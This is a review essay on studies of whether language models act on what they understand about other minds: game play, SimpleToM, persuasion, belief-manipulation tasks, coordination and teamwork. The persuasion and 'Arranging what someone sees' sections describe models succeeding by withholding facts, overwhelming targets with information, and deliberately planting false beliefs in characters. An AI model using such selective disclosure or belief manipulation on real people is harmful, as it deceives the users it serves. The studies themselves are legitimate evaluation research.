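The simplest partner plays 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors and chooses Rock every time. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. After a few rounds, a player should choose only Paper, which earns a point each time. A player who mixes the three moves evenly will win, tie and lose about equally often, for an average score of 0 and a regret of 1 per round, which is the shortfall from always playing Paper. Mixing evenly is the Nash equilibrium of this game, so no opponent can exploit it, but it also doesn't exploit an opponent who never changes.

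Many of the models mixed their moves roughly evenly. The table gives averages over opponents who always played Rock, always Paper or always Scissors. Its last column shows how much each player would have lost if it had played the best move against its own predictions.

| Player | Opponent's moves predicted | Points lost per 100 rounds | Points lost if it had used its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
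| Simple learning program | 97% | 8 | 4 |
| Llama 2 70B, base model | 97% | 97 | 5 |
| Llama 2 70B, chat version | 92% | 86 | 12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, instruction-tuned | 97% | 54 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32 billion parameters | 64% | 7 | 54 |

The Llama 2 base model predicted nearly all of its opponent's moves but played almost as if it hadn't. Putting a prediction of the opponent's move into the prompt did not solve the problem. Riemer and colleagues also told a newer model, Llama 3 70B, what the opponent's next move would be. It still lost 24 points per 100 rounds, or 15 when the prompt also stressed maximising the reward. Removing the table of payoffs from that second prompt reduced the loss to 10. A player who has been told the next move doesn't need theory of mind to win, so a lack of it can't explain these losses. The researchers suspect that the models had trouble reasoning over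 a long prompt.

The distilled model, which learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, had the opposite problem. It played very well against fixed opponents but predicted them poorly. Against opponents that responded tit-for-tat to its moves, it lost 91 points, while the learning program lost 22. It did much better against these opponents in the Battle of the Sexes and much worse in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

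Riemer and colleagues argue that adapting to someone does not require an explicit model of their mind. In reinforcement learning, an agent can build a model of its surroundings and plan with it, or learn directly which actions lead to reward, and both can in principle produce the same behaviour. A player who only notices that Paper keeps winning will do as well as one who thinks "she likes Rock". They accept that fine-tuning would easily solve these games, but developers rarely retrain a model for each user, so a chatbot has to adapt to a new person within the conversation.

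### Knowing that someone doesn't know

SimpleToM, a test that Yuling Gu and others introduced in 2024, had already shown a gap between recognising a person's state of mind and using it to predict or judge what they do. Each story comes with three questions. For example, if a shopper picks up a sealed carton of milk that has gone sour, the questions are whether she knows it is sour, whether she will pay for it, and whether paying would be reasonable.

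Saxena and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, correctly answered 99.4 percent of the questions about mental states, but only 28.9 percent of those about behaviour and 26.2 percent of those about judging that behaviour. Each question had two options, so guessing would give 50 percent. The model must therefore have erred systematically, presumably by expecting people to act on facts they didn't have.

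Reminding the model of the person's mental state raised its score on questions about behaviour to 63.2 percent. Showing it an answered question from a related story raised that score to 66 percent but lowered its score on questions about judgments to 14 percent, so learning to apply a belief in one way did not help the model apply it in another. The gap also depends on the test. Across three small models, it ranged from 21 to 72 points on SimpleToM but was at most 8.5 points on OpenToM, where the comparison was between questions about attitudes and questions about beliefs.

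### Persuading a program and persuading people

SimpleToM only requires models to make a prediction. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) requires them to act on what someone knows and wants. A persuader tries to get a target to choose proposal A over B and C. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine of these effects, but the target knows only five.

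With those five facts, the target prefers C. If it learned everything, it would choose B. To get it to choose A, the persuader must reveal two particular facts and withhold two others. A persuader who reveals n facts at random, possibly repeating some, succeeds with probability

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2 × (6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the second is the chance that both useful ones then come up. The result is highest, at 7.5 percent, with six facts.

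In the first experiment, the target was a program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and chose whatever best suited its assigned values. In later experiments the targets were people, who either played a role with assigned values or acted on their own values. In some games the persuader could see what the target knew and wanted, and in others it had to find out. The table shows how often the persuader succeeded. The only model tested was OpenAI's o3, from April 2025.

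| Target | Persuader | Could see what the target knew and wanted | Had to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | o3 | 65% | 6% |
| Program | People | 22% | 29% |
| Person with assigned values | o3 | 66% | 51% |
| Person with assigned values | People | 35% | 34% |
| Person with their own values | o3 | 94% | 43% |
| Person with their own values | People | 54% | 37% |

When o3 had to find out what the program knew and wanted, it did no better than chance. It asked fewer questions than people did (4.7 per game against 6.1) and revealed about twice as many facts (5.3 against 2.5). In one game, o3 spent its first three messages arguing that proposal A would speed up AI development and raise public trust. It didn't ask whether the program valued these things until the fourth message, and the program turned out to dislike both.

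With human targets, o3 did at least as well as human persuaders, although its lead was statistically reliable only when it could see the targets' state of mind. In the role-playing games where it had to find out their state of mind, it asked just 0.4 questions per game. People often volunteered what they wanted, so it had less need to ask. But this doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the facts that came up in those conversations would have persuaded the program in only 2 percent of games. Part of that difference comes from a rule that made the program keep its first choice in a tie, whereas a person might give way when the options are equally good. Moore and colleagues think that o3 also succeeded through rhetoric and the volume of information it gave.

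The human results are less precise than the program's. The researchers excluded many games because the target's first choice didn't match the stated values, and the 94 percent figure comes from only 18 games.

### Arranging what someone sees

We can also change what people believe without talking to them, by controlling what they see. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) reversed the Sally-Anne test, so that the task is to create a false belief instead of predicting one. In one task, Olivia has to end up in the cafeteria believing that the laptop is in the break room when it is in reception. The solution is to bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria and then move the laptop to reception. Harder tasks combine up to three such goals or involve beliefs about beliefs.

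Every task has a matching version in which the model reads a story that ends in the same situation and must answer every question about it correctly to pass. This allows a more direct comparison between acting and answering than the other studies offer. The table compares the two versions and is calculated from the results on 440 tasks that required a false belief.

| Who was tested | Answered all the questions | Brought the beliefs about |
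|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10.0% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| People | – | 54.8% |

Three models from 2025 show a large gap between answering questions about minds and succeeding at the matching tasks, but GPT-5, from the same year, shows none. It succeeded at 74 tasks whose questions it failed, and failed 62 whose questions it answered correctly. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models as agents may make them better at tasks presented in that form.

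GPT-5's lead over people is less certain. The 40 participants used a drag-and-drop display because people had done unexpectedly badly with text alone in a pilot, so the interface clearly affects how well people do. People's scores also varied less between settings such as a hospital and a wedding. The characters in these tasks are easy to manage because they go wherever the model sends them and do nothing on their own. Many of the tasks may be solvable with a fixed procedure of showing someone an object, sending them away and moving it.

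### Coordinating without talking

Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, gave models a partner who makes choices too. Their game depends on Schelling points, options that people choose without communicating because each expects the other to choose them. A tailor and a surgeon, both played by the same model, see the words "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches", and win if they pick the same one. The best choice depends on who knows what:

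| What the players know | Expected choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | Stitches | It suits both of them |
| Only the tailor knows the other's profession | Scalpel | The surgeon can only go by her own profession, and the tailor knows this |
| Neither knows the other's profession | Bicycle | It doesn't depend on either profession |

The researchers tested 14 models on ten such scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 2026, made the expected choices nearly every time in the first two conditions. Most of the other models, which were mainly small and open-weight, did so only 20 to 30 percent of the time in the second condition. When neither player knew the other's profession, even Gemini struggled unless it was prompted to think about what the other player knew. Many failures occurred because models confused their own knowledge with the other player's. In other cases,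 the models correctly described who knew what but still failed to coordinate.

However, the last condition may be unfair. A tailor who sees "scalpel" on the list could guess that the other player is a surgeon and sensibly choose "stitches". Rocca and colleagues attribute most failures in this condition to players choosing a word that suited their own profession, but they have not yet tested people, so we don't know how many people would choose "bicycle".

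### Partners who need to be told

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) puts several agents in a simulated house, gives each one private information, bars each from some rooms and limits their messages. For example, one agent may know which cabinet an object belongs in, while only another can reach it. Before accepting a task, the researchers checked that agents could complete it when they all had all the information. At the end of each attempt, they also asked the agents what their teammates knew.

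The main result is that none of seven models, including GPT-5.4, completed any of the hard tasks in all three attempts, although the models averaged 45 percent on the questions about knowledge. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because the 45 percent is an average over single attempts. On single attempts, the models completed about 5 percent of the hard tasks on average. The table compares single attempts for four of the models.

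| Model | Standard tasks completed | Standard questions right | Hard tasks completed | Hard questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

On the standard tasks, the Gemini models did better at acting than at answering questions. The researchers built the hard set mainly from examples that GPT-5.4 and two other models failed to complete, which would by itself produce low completion rates. The hard set's questions also seem to have been easier than the standard ones, since all four models did better on them.

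The researchers examined 40 of the failures, and 37 involved poor coordination over who knew what. In one, an agent opened a fridge but never told the teammates who needed to know. In another, an agent sent the number of the right cabinet only after its partners had put the object in the wrong one.

The newest models in these studies did much better at sharing information. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, tested 19 models, including Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The study scored each model only on tasks it could solve alone when given all the facts. The five leading models succeeded 88 percent of the time when a teammate held a decisive fact without realising its importance, but only 45 percent when a teammate with a key fact became upset and withdrew.

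The models fully passed 14 percent of the tests in which a teammate pressed for a larger share and threatened to leave. They asked what the teammate needed in 99 percent of these runs, but then accepted the teammate's weaker offer in 81 percent. They may have failed to act on what they had learned, or they may have been willing to compromise, since the scoring rewards firmness and the agreements kept most of the combined value. Wu and colleagues did not separately ask the models what their teammates felt or wanted, so the low scores don't show whether the models misread their teammates or chose the wrong response.

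### Why acting can lag behind answering

One explanation is that training has rewarded models more for answering than for adapting. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting that an opponent will play Rock again, but not for playing Paper. This fits the Llama 2 results well, and it may explain why GPT-5, which was trained to act as an agent, shows no gap between answering and acting on Slater and colleagues' tasks. It fits Claude Sonnet 4.5 less well, since that model was also trained for agentic work and still did much worse at acting than at answering. Preference training may also contribute, because a model that learned to answer before asking questions would behave much as o3 did with the program.

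Acting may also require planning and memory that answering the questions doesn't. In Slater and colleagues' tasks, a model can answer each question separately, but it has to achieve all the goals at once. Llama 3's losses when it knew the next move also suggest a problem unrelated to understanding minds. Moore and colleagues concede that planning, memory or the program's unhelpfulness might explain o3's failure. Juneja's and Wu's groups checked that their tasks were possible with full information, which rules out some causes. But an agent with full information doesn't need to decide whom to tell, what to ask or when, so these checks don't rule out difficulty planning a conversation.

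The models may also never have had the understanding their answers suggested. They may have answered questions about a story using a shortcut that doesn't help them decide what to do. This is plausible for the small models that failed SimpleToM's questions about behaviour, and it would explain why examples helped them with one kind of question and hurt them with another. It is less plausible for GPT-5, which did well at both answering questions and acting.

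Slater and colleagues' paired tasks could help separate these explanations. For example, a camera that records only the room it is in could take Olivia's place. The goal would be to get the laptop into reception while the camera's last recording of it shows it in the break room. The necessary moves are the same, so the planning and memory demands should be too. A model that fails equally with the camera and with Olivia probably has trouble planning. If it fails only with Olivia, the researchers could ask it before each move what she believes. Wrong answers would suggest that it doesn't understand her belief, while right answers followed by wrong moves would suggest that it doesn't use what it understands.

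To test the role of training, researchers could train one copy of a model to answer questions about such scenes and another to act in them, using the same scenes and the same amount of practice. If rewarding answers caused the gap between answering and acting, practice in acting should reduce it more than practice in answering, including with partners unlike those in training. If it does, training through interaction would be a sensible remedy.

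### Success without reasoning about minds

Riemer and colleagues define an ability by the problem it solves, so they would count successful adaptation whatever produces it. In their own experiment, the simple learning program beats Llama 2 on their measure of functional theory of mind, although few people would say the program understands anyone.

They might reply that a test needs partners who call for different behaviour. They measure this by taking the best reply to one partner and calculating its regret against another. Paper falls short of the best reply by 0 points per round against constant Rock, 1 against constant Paper and 2 against constant Scissors, for an average regret of 1. A player with a single habit can't do well against all three. But a learning program can still do well by trial and error, and in most social situations we don't get 100 attempts with the same person.

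Requiring explicit reasoning about minds would be too strict, because people often manage without it. When human persuaders had to find out what a role-playing human target wanted, they asked only 1.6 questions per game, far fewer than when the target was a program. Moore and colleagues suggest that such reasoning takes effort and that people save it for when nothing easier works. A salesman who gives everyone the same pitch may sell a lot, so we can tell whether he understands his customers only when the pitch is wrong for one of them.

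A model's success should count as social understanding if it continues when a partner's knowledge or wishes change so that the usual approach would fail. This requires less than a single causal model of the mind, but it still excludes persuasion that works by volume alone. By this standard, GPT-5's success at arranging what characters see is better evidence than o3's success at persuading people, even though GPT-5's characters went wherever it sent them.
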